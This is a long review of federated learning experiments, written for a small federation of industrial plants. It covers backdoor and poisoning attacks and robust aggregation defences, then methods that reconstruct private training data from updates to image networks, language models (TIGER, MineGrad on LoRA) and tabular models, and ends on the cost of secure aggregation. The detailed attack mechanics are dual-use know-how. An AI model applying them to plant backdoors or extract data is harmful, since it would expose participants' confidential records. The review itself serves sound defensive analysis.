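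For small federations they tested only false labels, in a simulation with 50 organisations, and found them completely ineffective even against plain averaging. They ruled out crafted updates without testing them, arguing that the participants are companies under contract with professionally maintained software, and that an attacker would have to stay inside one of them for a long time. These assumptions may fit a bank better than a pump station. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, cite Stuxnet, malware that targeted industrial control systems, as evidence that such stealthy and selective attacks happen.

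### Backdoors under practical conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also aimed for realistic conditions when they tested backdoors. Their software, TFLlib, simulated 100 participants, and the server picked ten at random for each round. Between 1% and 10% of the participants were malicious. The server used plain weighted averaging with no defence, which they found to be the usual choice on industrial platforms.

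They tested six backdoor attacks: model replacement, the distributed and edge-case backdoors, Neurotoxin, CerP (in which several attackers coordinate updates that look harmless individually) and A3FL (which adapts during training). The data covered three types:

| Type of data | Data sets | Model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 (photographs), FEMNIST (handwriting) | ResNet18 | 2,000 |
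| Text | AGNews (news topics), IMDB (film reviews) | TinyBERT | 500 |
| Tables | Purchase100 (shopping histories), Texas100 (hospital records) | Small fully connected network | 500 |

The experiments tested all six attacks on images, but only four on text and tables. In the "ideal" setting, the participants had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the "practical" setting, their data differed, slower participants trained for fewer passes, and some updates never arrived.

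Earlier studies usually reported how often the trigger worked after the final round. Chen and colleagues instead averaged over the last tenth of training. If $a_t$ is the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants after round $t$, and $m$ is the number of rounds in that last tenth, their two measures are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} a_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}(a_t-\mu)^2}$$

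where $T$ is the total number of rounds. A backdoor that alternates between 95% and 5% has a mean of 50% and a spread of 45 points, while the old measure would give 95% or 5% depending on when training stopped. They calculated the same two figures for accuracy on ordinary inputs, since an attack that visibly damages the model is likely to alert the operator.

In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many data sets, and their results were fairly stable. In the practical setting, results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On the hospital records, the edge-case backdoor still worked consistently, but the distributed backdoor, model replacement and Neurotoxin did poorly whatever the proportion of attackers. On the shopping histories, the distributed backdoor succeeded at one proportion of attackers, but ordinary accuracy also collapsed at that proportion.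 Adding attackers did not reliably make the attack more successful.

Several attacks still remained strong on CIFAR-10 and on both text data sets, and the stronger ones on text reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Model replacement may have performed poorly partly because Chen and colleagues ruled out multiplying updates, which the attack relies on. They did so because multiplication damages ordinary accuracy and so gives the attacker away. They also do not specify the triggers, the target labels or the share of poisoned records where these differ between attacks.

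TFLlib includes attacks that aim only to lower accuracy. The paper defines two measures of their effect, the average loss of accuracy over the last tenth of training and the spread of that loss. Chen and colleagues left out the results, which were incomplete, so the study does not show how well these attacks work under practical conditions.

### From a hundred participants to six

A federation of six plants gives an attacker opportunities that random sampling takes away:

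| | 1 attacker among 100, 10 drawn per round | 10 attackers among 100, 10 drawn per round | 1 attacker among 6, all take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' share of participants | 1% | 10% | 17% |
| Rounds with no attacker | 90% | 33% | None |
| Chance that a given attacker joins five chosen rounds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Certain |

Chen and colleagues use the figure of one in 100,000 to show how unrealistic it is to assume a sustained attack. But one of the six plants could sustain an attack just by taking part in training. Honest participants in their experiments also had whole rounds without the attacker in which they could overwrite a backdoor, and the six plants never have such a round.

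The pump federation resembles the ideal setting in that factory computers on wired connections finish their training and deliver their updates, but their data differ, as in the practical setting. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks partly to attackers missing rounds. But the malicious participants were randomly sampled in both settings, so the comparison does not show how much sampling alone contributes. Multiplying an update can also be less conspicuous in a small federation, since plant A needs a factor of only 2.5.

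The study's reassurance therefore doesn't carry over to six plants. The experiments do not show that backdoors would succeed there either.

### Robust rules when everyone takes part

Zhang and colleagues had every participant train in every round, as in a small federation. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image tasks, with similar and differing data and two ways of training, 2,040 combinations in all. The table gives their averages for digit recognition when participants take several training steps per round. The accuracy columns average over eight kinds of crafted update. The last two columns give the success rate of targeted misclassification, averaged over false labels and six backdoors, so lower is better.

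| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, differing data | Targeted success, similar data | Targeted success, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1% | 56.5% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 48.8% | 82.7% | 60.7% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 21.0% | 13.8% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 98.5% when participants' data were similar and 91.4% when they differed. Against crafted updates, the trimmed mean was no better than plain averaging, and it was worse when the data differed. Krum worked well against targeted attacks as long as the data were similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when participants' data differ, as is normal in factories. On the photographs, the gaps between the rules were smaller, and with differing data the median reached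 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for plain averaging.

Simple attacks did as much harm as sophisticated ones. Averaged over all the defences, noise lowered accuracy on the photographs from 71.2% to 50.3%, and the attack by Fang and colleagues lowered it to 50.5%. A Little Is Enough lowered it only to 70.1%. Attacks with false labels achieved their target in 9.1% of cases, compared with 74.2% for attacks with a basic trigger.

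FLTrust, the strongest rule in the table, depends on a small, clean data set that the server holds. In each round the server trains on this data and compares every update with its own result. Each participant gets the weight

$$S_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between its update and the server's. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own. Suppose that the server's update for two parameters is (3, 4), which has length 5. A plant that sends (4, 3) gets a weight of 0.96, and one that sends (−30, −40) gets zero. An attacker who sends (30, −20), nearly at a right angle, gets a weight of 0.055, and its update shrinks to length 5.

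In the attack by Mouri and colleagues, each malicious participant works alone. It computes an honest update, adds a fixed harmful direction and uses the shared models it has received so far to judge how large the addition can be. It does not need to know the server's aggregation rule. The attack got past eight defences on six data sets, but again a server with trusted data could resist it. Mouri and colleagues object that such a server breaks the principle of keeping data with the participants.

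They also consider collusion between organisations unrealistic, because an attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks. Collusion matters less if an attack needs only one plant. Earlier attacks typically needed about 20% of the participants, which is 200,000 phones in a group of a million but only slightly more than one plant in a group of six.

The pump operators could probably assemble a clean data set from a test bench or from records that each firm agrees to release. It would have to cover every kind of pump and fluid. If it had no data on thick fluid, plant F's honest updates might point away from the server's and lose most of their weight.

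### Tests on industrial tasks

Experiments on factory data are few and small. Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing*, used sensor data from a machine that builds titanium parts by melting metal powder with a laser. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish between normal operation, a missing laser and missing powder. They divided the data unevenly among five simulated factories, one of which relabelled 90% of its "normal" records as "no powder".

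With all five factories in the average, the shared model reached 35.07% accuracy. A filter that groups updates with similar directions then kept three factories, and accuracy rose to 98.05%.

The experiment cannot show how much of the difference the attack caused. The attacker was already the weakest factory before it changed any labels, with a local accuracy of 45.27%, and the filter also removed an honest factory that scored 50.33%. The other three scored between 96.48% and 100% on their own. Averaging in two weak models might have worsened the result without any sabotage, and the paper includes no run with five honest factories. Accuracy was also identical in all five rounds, so repeated training seems to have changed nothing. The weighted F1 score after filtering was only 0.80, which is hard to reconcile with 98% accuracy on the same records.

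Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested network intrusion detection with three participants, one of which reversed up to 60% of its labels. The shared model's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96%. However, the server pooled 100 decision trees from each participant and let them vote, rather than averaging parameters, so the 200 honest trees could always outvote the attacker's 100. Muallem and colleagues expect plain averaging to do worse but have not yet tested it.

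More usefully, the experiments suggest that a server with shared test data could catch the attacker by testing each participant's model separately. The attacker's model dropped to 97.65% accuracy when the attacker reversed 40% of its labels and to 84.33% at 60%, while the honest participants' models stayed accurate. At 20%, the attacker's model still scored 99.82%, so the tampering would be hard to notice. These figures come from a single run. In a federation whose plants differ, the test would also flag an honest plant whose model suits only its own machines.

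### Losses without an attacker

*Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection* (Villegas-Ch, 2026) shows that federated training can perform much worse than training on pooled data even when every participant is honest. The study trained a model to recognise abnormal behaviour in industrial and medical devices, using 71,980 records from three sources. Training on the pooled data gave a recall (the share of anomalies found) of 0.993. Federated training with plain averaging gave 0.530, and only 0.290 on the medical devices. The drop was caused by differences between the participants' data, though an operator might well suspect sabotage.

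The area under the ROC curve was still 0.995. This is the probability that the model scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal record. The model therefore ranked the records almost perfectly, but its scores had shifted, so many anomalies fell below the alarm threshold. For example, if failing pumps score 0.45 and healthy ones 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 misses every failure, while a threshold of 0.25 catches them all.

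False labels can leave the same traces. If participants relabel a random half of their failed pumps as healthy, the model estimates the probability of failure at about half its true value. A pump that should score 0.90 then scores 0.45, and the ranking hardly changes. Lowering the threshold corrects for the low scores in both cases, but it does not show whether anyone tampered with the labels. With pooled data, investigators could inspect the records and the training logs (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026, *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*), but in federated learning the records stay in the plants.

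An aggregation rule meant to resist tampering can reduce accuracy more than the tampering itself. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on photographs held in different mixtures by 1,000 participants. Accuracy was 86.6% with the plain average and the trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median and 46.9% with Krum. The six operators could run their chosen rule for a few weeks while they have no reason to suspect anyone, and compare it with plain averaging on each plant's own records. They would then know how much accuracy each plant loses under the rule and have a baseline for judging a later drop.

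## Experiments on reconstructing data from updates

An honest plant can leak data by taking part in training, because its updates contain information about its records. If only one record activates a neuron in a fully connected first layer, dividing the gradient of the neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias recovers that record exactly. But most updates blend many records, and many networks do not begin with a fully connected layer. Researchers have therefore built attacks that search for records that would produce the observed update, or that alter the model so that its updates reveal more.

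### Searching for a record that fits

An attacker who holds the shared model can compute the gradient that any invented record would produce. In *gradient matching*, the attacker starts with a random record, compares its gradient with the one the participant sent, and adjusts the record to bring the two closer. Repeating this thousands of times amounts to solving

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\; g^*\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

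Here $g^*$ is the participant's gradient, $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $y$ is the record's label and $d$ measures the difference between the two gradients. $R$ penalises implausible records, such as photographs full of speckle, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 1 and a bias of 0, and its error signal is the prediction minus the true value. A plant trains on a reading of 3 with a true value of 1, so the error signal is 2 and the gradients are 6 for the weight and 2 for the bias. An attacker who knows the true value guesses a reading of 2, which gives gradients of 2 and 1. The squared distance from the real gradients is 16 + 1 = 17. A guess of 2.5 reduces the distance to 5.3, and a guess of 3 reduces it to zero. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient would be quicker here, but the search also works on networks where division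 can't recover the input.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the method, with public code that attacked simple models such as LeNet, a small early image network. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) compared only the directions of the two gradients. It also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images, and recovered larger photographs from ResNets. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), the basic objective has hardly changed since.

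The search can return the wrong records when different records produce the same gradient. In the earlier example, two pump readings of 72 °C and 80 °C gave summed gradients of 22.4, 1.12 and 0.3. A single reading of 74.7 °C and 3.73 mm/s with an error signal of 0.3 would give the same three numbers. A network with more neurons rules out many such false solutions, but each additional record in the batch adds unknowns.

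### Three families of attack

In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify gradient matching as an optimisation-based attack, distinct from generative and analytic attacks. Generative attacks use a network that has learned to produce realistic images. In one version, the attacker searches over the network's short input instead of over every pixel, which makes the search much easier. The result looks convincing but may not be the training image, so an attacker might obtain a plausible picture of a cracked casting without learning what the plant's own casting looked like. Other versions recover the actual image, but they need either a model that uses the sigmoid activation function or a data set similar to the participant's.

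Analytic attacks use formulas to calculate the records from the updates. Most of them need a dishonest server that first changes the model's structure or parameters. Guo and colleagues found these attacks effective but easy for participants to detect. They consider gradient matching the most practical family of attacks because it needs no outside help, although its results were poor.

They also proved an upper limit on the error of a matching attack. One term in it grows with

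$$\sqrt{B \cdot C \cdot H \cdot W}$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch and $C$, $H$ and $W$ are the number of colour channels, the height and the width. Going from one image to 16 makes this term four times as large, and going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels makes it seven times as large. The proof assumes that the search problem has a single smooth valley, which is not generally true of neural networks. Since it limits the error only from above, it can't guarantee that any image is safe, but it agrees with the trend in their experiments.

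Matching also worked less well on well-trained models and on batches in which many records had the same label, because the gradients of different records then resemble one another. Both conditions apply to healthy pumps late in training, but a failing pump's gradient differs from theirs. Suppose a logistic regression, a model with one output neuron, gives each healthy pump a failure probability of 0.1% and a pump that is about to fail only 10%. In a batch of 40 records, the failing pump has an error signal of −0.9, while the signals of the other 39 add up to +0.039. If the failing pump's bearing is at 95 °C and the others average 72 °C, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 96 °C, close to the failing pump's temperature. In this simple model, the update reveals the rare failure more clearly than any other record, and the failure may be what the plant most wants to hide.

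Guo and colleagues advise participants to use larger batches and several local steps, and to check the model they receive for alterations.

### Images

Valadi and colleagues tested how much a curious server could recover from modern image networks. They made the attack easier by using a single image in most tests, training for one step, giving the attacker the correct label, and choosing target images because they were easy to attack.

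They also strengthened the attack. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their values by the mean and variance of the current batch. These layers keep running averages that participants may send along with their updates. By default, a new running average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's own mean. The server knows the old average $\mu_{t-1}$, because it sent it out, and receives the new one, $\mu_t$. It can therefore compute

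$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_t - 9\,\mu_{t-1}$$

If an average of 2.0 comes back as 2.3, the batch had a mean of 5.0. The attacker then penalises any guess whose statistics differ from those recovered for the batch. This calculation is exact only if the participant takes a single training step.

| Network | Images | Training | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | One photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | Usual | Coarse shapes and colours |
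| Swin-T | Two photographs, 224 × 224 | Usual | Almost only noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | One photograph, 224 × 224 | Usual | Faint overall colour |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T | One photograph, 224 × 224 | Usual | Almost only noise |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T, adapted to small images | 32 × 32 | Usual | Accurate images |
| ResNet18, newer layer order | 16 photographs, 32 × 32 | Usual | Recognisable content |
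| ResNet18, original layer order | 16 photographs, 32 × 32 | Usual | Nothing recognisable |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR (object detectors) | One photograph | Usual | Noise or faint colour |
| YOLOv8-nano | One photograph | Fixed normalisation | Faint but visible structure |

The two ResNet18 networks are the same size and differ only in whether normalisation comes before or after the convolution in each block. The original version also became vulnerable when participants normalised with fixed averages instead of the batch's own. Valadi and colleagues suggest that input-dependent normalisation makes the gradient harder to invert. They describe this as a pattern rather than a proven cause, because RetinaNet resisted the attack even with fixed normalisation.

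An attack may fail only because its search was poor. To test for this, Valadi and colleagues took points along a path from random noise to the true image and compared a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. For YOLOv8-nano and DETR in their usual training, the best random step improved the gradient match more in 97% and 91% of comparisons. For RetinaNet, which usually trains with fixed normalisation, the figure was 68%, rising to 88% when normalisation depended on the input. The gradient therefore gave little guidance to an attacker starting from noise. At 224 × 224 pixels the test could not tell vulnerable networks from resistant ones, so the only evidence that the large classifiers resist reconstruction is that attacks on them failed.

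Low numerical precision can also make an attack appear to fail when the data can be reconstructed. For YOLOv8-nano with fixed normalisation, the quantity the attacker minimises varied by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path. The attack returned a uniform grey image in single precision but succeeded in double precision.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that a curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised classifiers and detectors, even when a participant trains on a single image. Swin-T is a partial exception in their results. The conclusion does not cover attackers with learned prior knowledge, dishonest servers or data other than images. They acknowledge that an earlier attack, GradViT, used statistics from another pretrained network to recover 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. Each of their settings used a single target image,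 and they chose the large photograph for its vulnerability on Swin-T, which may have made the other networks look safer than they are.

For factories, the main gap concerns small networks. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical-imaging models, which have few layers and use low-resolution images, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. A small network that a plant trains on cropped pictures of solder joints may resemble them too.

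Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated-learning company with a commercial interest in reassuring results. Guo and colleagues, who work at universities, also found that matching attacks perform poorly on large images and large batches, so the general trend does not depend on one company's tests. They also found that when participants adjust only a small set of parameters in a large pretrained model, attackers can still recover small images but not high-resolution ones.

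### Text that a server can read

Text is more exposed than photographs because it consists of *tokens*, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. An attacker who reconstructs a token approximately can recover it exactly by picking the nearest entry on the list.

Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, attacked transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each token by a long list of numbers, its embedding. Let the rows of the matrix $Z$ be the embeddings that enter an attention layer, and let the layer multiply them by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get $Q = ZW_Q$. Then

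$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

so every column of the gradient is a mixture of the embeddings in the batch. Suppose that embeddings have three numbers and the text contains two tokens, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Every column of the gradient then has a zero in third place. A token with the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) lies at a distance of 0.8 from the plane that the columns span, so it cannot have been in the text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a short text fills only a small part of that space.

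An earlier attack, DAGER, checked every token on the list against this plane and kept those that lay in it. A little noise in the gradient tilts the plane, so the true tokens also fail the check. Kalikman and colleagues instead start from random embeddings, move them gradually towards the planes of the first 15 layers, and then choose the token nearest to each. If the model processes text from left to right, the attacker can recover one token at a time.

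The attack was tested on Google's language model Gemma-3-4B with 16-token texts from Wikipedia. The table gives the overlap between the recovered and true tokens (ROUGE-1 score, in per cent) when random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every number in the gradient.

| Texts in the batch | No noise | $\sigma = 0.0001$ | $\sigma = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
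| 2 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero with the smallest amount of noise tested. On a model that reads in both directions, where the attacker has to recover all tokens together, TIGER scored 90.8 on one text and 60.3 on 16 texts. A noise level of only 0.00001 reduced these scores to 48.1 and 22.3. Scores near 20 probably mean little, because an older attack that barely worked scored 9.8 on one text but 23.3 on 16, where common words can match by chance.

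These tests added noise without clipping, so the noise gave no formal privacy guarantee. Gemma's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly suffered until $\sigma$ exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest noise tested against the attack, so a participant could probably add more noise than Kalikman and colleagues tried without greatly reducing the model's accuracy. The attack assumes that the server sees an individual participant's gradient and knows the number and length of the texts, and that the total number of tokens is smaller than the embedding dimension. Kalikman and colleagues did not test the attack against secure aggregation.

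A dishonest server can do more than a curious one. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) attacks LoRA, a common way to adapt a large pretrained model with less computation. Participants freeze the model and train only two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, that they add to some of its layers. They send gradients for these matrices alone, so a curious server has much less information from which to reconstruct their data.

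Sami and colleagues let the server prepare the frozen model as well as the small matrices. A transformer adds a set of numbers to each token to mark its position in the text. The server makes these numbers large and different for every position, and it sets the other parameters so that the tokens pass through the layers unchanged. Each column of $B$'s gradient is a weighted sum of all the tokens, and these changes make the token at one chosen position outweigh the rest. With four columns in each matrix, one layer reveals four tokens, so four layers reveal a 16-token text.

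The server recovered single texts perfectly or almost perfectly with three of the four models. In batches of eight texts, it recovered between 97.8% and 99.8% of the tokens, depending on the data set. In batches of 64, it recovered between 41.6% and 52.2%. The attack also produced close copies of small photographs.

The altered model is useless for its real task because it assigns every text to the same category with near certainty. Sami and colleagues argue that people rarely watch training that runs in the background, and that one round is enough to steal the data. Factories are better placed to notice the alteration. The Siemens factories test new shared models before using them, and a plant that also ran this test before training would see at once that the altered model gives every input the same answer.

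### Text that another participant can read

Shrikanth and colleagues showed that a participant can recover other participants' sentences without seeing any single update. The attacker subtracts its own gradient from the average, which leaves the average of everyone else's, and then works through the rest in a loop:

1. It lists the tokens that occur in the other participants' texts. In many models each token has its own row of parameters at the input, and only the rows of tokens in the texts have a gradient other than zero.
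2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, preferring continuations that fit the gradient and that the language model considers likely.
3. It computes the gradient of each candidate and checks whether that gradient is present in the average.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences that pass and starts again with what is left.

To check a candidate sentence in step 3, the attacker estimates for each token how strongly the candidate's gradient appears in the average. If three tokens all give a scale of 0.50, the sentence was probably in the data. Scales of 0.50, 0.13 and −0.20 mean that only some of its words were. The attacker requires at least three tokens to agree, including one near the end, to avoid accepting half a sentence.

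Step 4 reveals sentences that were hidden by others with larger gradients. Suppose the other participants trained on two maintenance notes, whose gradients for two parameters are (4, 1) and (0.3, 0.5). The first note dominates the average, (2.15, 0.75). Once the attacker has guessed that note, it subtracts half of (4, 1) and is left with (0.15, 0.25), which is half the gradient of the second note. It can then check guesses at the second note without interference from the first.

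In one experiment, four other participants each trained on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes recovered another 49, for a total of 78.1%, and none of the accepted sentences was wrong. On batches with more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, where earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly, the best result was 80.2%. The smallest tests took about a minute on one graphics processor.

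The recovery rate fell as the average covered more text. It was between 41% and 43% with 512 short sentences and approached zero in the largest tests. On longer texts, emails of up to 96 tokens, only two thirds of the sentences the attack accepted were exact. The attack works best on one type of transformer. A reduced version for GPT-2, which has a different structure, was right on 38 of the 57 sentences it accepted.

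Neither secure aggregation nor encrypting the updates under a key that the plants share would stop this attack, because the attacker uses only its own gradient and the averaged model that every participant receives. Clipping had no effect, but random noise on the shared gradient reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. Noise may not remain effective, because the attack, like DAGER, accepts or rejects candidates by strict numerical thresholds. Kalikman and colleagues overcame DAGER's weakness to noise by replacing such thresholds with a gradual search. Recovery also fell to zero when the server applied the average with FedAdam, a rule that rescales every parameter's change, but Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes the rule into account might overcome this defence.

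The attack assumes that each participant contributes one raw gradient, computed from the model that the server sent out. Federated Averaging normally combines many local steps, which makes the subtraction inexact. Shrikanth and colleagues nevertheless report the same recovery in 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. A likely explanation is that the model changed so little during local training that the steps nearly added up to one gradient. There is no reason to expect the same result if plant A's 500 steps per round change the model noticeably.

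### Tables

A wrong row in a reconstructed table is hard to spot, but Diana and colleagues designed an attack that lets the attacker prove which reconstructions are correct. It requires a dishonest server and a network whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU activation.

The server gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so each neuron responds only to records whose weighted sum is above its own threshold. Suppose the weighted sum is the temperature, and one neuron responds above 70 °C and the next above 75 °C. A plant trains on the two earlier readings, (72, 3.1) with an error signal of 0.2 and (80, 5.0) with an error signal of 0.1.

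| | Temperature weight | Vibration weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the 70 °C neuron (both readings) | 22.4 | 1.12 | 0.3 |
| Gradient of the 75 °C neuron (second reading) | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 14.4 | 0.62 | 0.2 |

Dividing the differences gives 72 and 3.1, the values in the first reading. The subtraction is exact because the server also sets the later layers to process every record in the same way.

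If both readings fell between the same two thresholds, the division would return a blend of them. The server therefore changes the weights of the last layer before the next round, which changes the error signals. If the error signals for the two readings go from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.3, the division gives 74.7 and 3.73 in one round and 78 and 4.5 in the next. A single record would give the same result in both rounds. The complete test uses linear algebra to compare a slice of the data with the narrower slices that replace it in the next round. The server then divides only the slices that hold more than one record.

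On 2,048 census records, the server recovered every record within 11 rounds and confirmed them all by the twelfth. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with advance knowledge of how close together the records were. The new attack also recovered the value the model was learning to predict, such as a person's income.

In these tests, each participant sent a single gradient computed over all its records. Diana and colleagues also tried ordinary local training on 1,024 records, with 30 rounds of attack. The table gives the average number of records they recovered, with the number of false ones in brackets.

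| Passes over the data | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 (18) | 803 (47) | 804 (182) |
| 2 | 419 (20) | 647 (57) | 863 (116) |
| 3 | 324 (29) | 521 (68) | 761 (136) |
| 5 | 259 (27) | 403 (68) | 547 (138) |

The attacker still recovered a quarter of the records after 40 training steps (five passes with batches of 128). The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the thresholds moved little during training. A higher learning rate would probably protect the records better.

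The attack has weaknesses that a plant could exploit. Its first layer has a thousand neurons with identical weights, which is easy to spot, although participants in the experiments trained on whatever model they received. The proof behind the certificate also assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Each pump record has four readings, so at most four records can be linearly independent, and the proof does not cover the crowded slices at the start of the search.

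A curious server has fewer ways to reconstruct tabular data. Diana and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that searches ten to thirty times for data that would produce the observed update, then treats the quarter of the values that vary least between runs as the most reliable. The results remain noisy and incomplete. Later analytic attacks recover exact records from batches of up to 200 without altering the model, but only if the batch has fewer records than each record has values. This condition protects a pump model with four readings per record if it trains on batches of four or more, but it would not protect a model that takes in a vibration signal of 1,000 values and trains on batches of 40.

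### Sensor series

Industrial models often learn from series of measurements. *TS-Inverse* (2025) adapts gradient matching to such data, attacking models that forecast electricity demand from smart-meter readings. The attacker is a curious server that watches the updates. It first uses similar data from elsewhere to train a second model, which estimates from a gradient the range in which each reading probably lies. The search then penalises readings outside that range, and series that lack a regular rhythm or a smooth trend. If the estimated range for eight in the morning is 2 to 4 kilowatts, the range penalty applies to a guess of 6 but not to a guess of 3.

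The tests covered four data sets and five types of forecasting model. For the non-recurrent models, which don't process a series one step at a time, the reconstruction error was two to ten times lower than with earlier attacks. This relative improvement doesn't by itself show that the reconstructed curves are accurate enough to be useful.

Pumps that run in shifts also follow a regular pattern, so the same penalties might help an attacker recover a plant's operating hours. They should help less with a failure, because the search would favour a normal-looking curve over one that breaks the pattern. Diana and colleagues ran one of their tests on another kind of sensor data, 561 features computed from smartphone motion sensors. Their server recovered most of these records but missed some because of rounding errors. Neither set of experiments used readings from production machines.

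### Learning about the data without reconstructing it

A competitor may not need complete records. It could use *membership inference* to test whether a particular record was in a participant's training data, or *property inference* to learn facts about the data as a whole, such as how often a plant's pumps fail. Guo and colleagues classify both separately from reconstruction.

Sami and colleagues consider reconstruction more dangerous than membership inference, because membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. In industry, however, a competitor might obtain a sensor log from a shared supplier and want to know whether it came from plant C. Shrikanth and colleagues in effect run a membership test on candidate sentences when they check whether a given sentence contributed to the average.

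Differential privacy limits how well such tests can work. If an attacker initially thinks plant F is as likely to have taken part as not, a guarantee for whole plants with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ keeps the attacker's confidence in either answer to at most about 62%, apart from the small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.

Properties of a plant's data can be very easy to read from a single gradient. Suppose the plants train a network to recognise which of five products is on the line, and it initially gives each product a probability of 0.2. The gradient of each output neuron's bias is the average probability the model gave to that product minus the product's true share of the records. If plant C's five bias gradients are −0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, its production is 70% the first product, 10% the second, 20% the third and neither of the other two.

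Larger batches protect individual records but make this estimate of the product mix more representative. Several local steps make it less accurate, because the model's predictions change between steps. Secure aggregation reveals only the combined mix of all the plants, but a participant can still learn from it what its competitors make on average. Valadi and colleagues, who report the most reassuring results on images, say their study leaves open the question of such leaks.

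### Conditions and outcomes

The table lists the main experiments and the conditions under which each attack worked or failed. "One local step" means that the participant sent a single gradient.

| Study and model | Data | Attacker | Batch size | Local steps | Outcome | Not tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues: modern classifiers and detectors | Photographs | Curious server | 1 | 1 | Failed, except for a partial image from Swin-T | Factory images, small inspection networks |
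| Kalikman and colleagues: Gemma-3-4B | Wikipedia texts | Curious server | 1 to 8 texts | 1 | 92% to 99% token overlap without noise | Maintenance notes |
| Sami and colleagues: RoBERTa with LoRA | News, reviews, questions | Dishonest server | 8 and 64 texts | 1 | At least 97.8% of tokens for 8 texts, 41.6% to 52.2% for 64 | Maintenance notes |
| Shrikanth and colleagues: Pythia-160M | Film reviews | Participant | 32 texts from each of four others | 1 | 78.1% of sentences exact | Maintenance notes |
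| Diana and colleagues: fully connected network | Census records | Dishonest server | 2,048 | 1 | All records in 11 rounds | Machine readings |
| Diana and colleagues: fully connected network | Census records | Dishonest server | 128 | 40 | A quarter of 1,024 records in 30 rounds | Machine readings |
| *TS-Inverse*: forecasting networks | Electricity demand | Curious server | – | – | Error 2 to 10 times lower than earlier attacks, except on recurrent networks | Machine readings |

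## Experiments on protected aggregation

Most servers in the reconstruction experiments could read each participant's update. Masking and homomorphic encryption prevent this. Since 2017, researchers have measured how much time and traffic these methods add and how much they reduce accuracy. They have also shown how a dishonest server can get around the protection, and have tried several ways to detect false updates that the server cannot read.

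### The cost of masking

In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues measured the performance of their masking protocol, which they designed with phones in mind. With 1,024 participants contributing about a million 16-bit values each, a participant's traffic was 1.73 times what it would have been without masks. With 16,384 participants and 16 million values each, the factor was 1.98. The server's time depended mainly on dropouts. For 500 participants and 100,000 values each, the server needed about two seconds if nobody dropped out but more than two minutes if 30% did, because it had to recompute the masks that each missing participant shared with all the others.

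In 2026, Liao and colleagues timed their own protocol, which builds on the same double masking, on a single thread of a desktop computer. With 20 participants and 100,000 parameters, the steps of one round take each participant about 2.1 seconds in total. Masking the update takes 0.9 seconds, and removing the masks, which their protocol assigns to the participants, takes 0.8. With 100 participants, the total is 8.8 seconds. Each mask takes about 40 milliseconds for a model of this size, so a plant in a federation of six would need less than a second per round.

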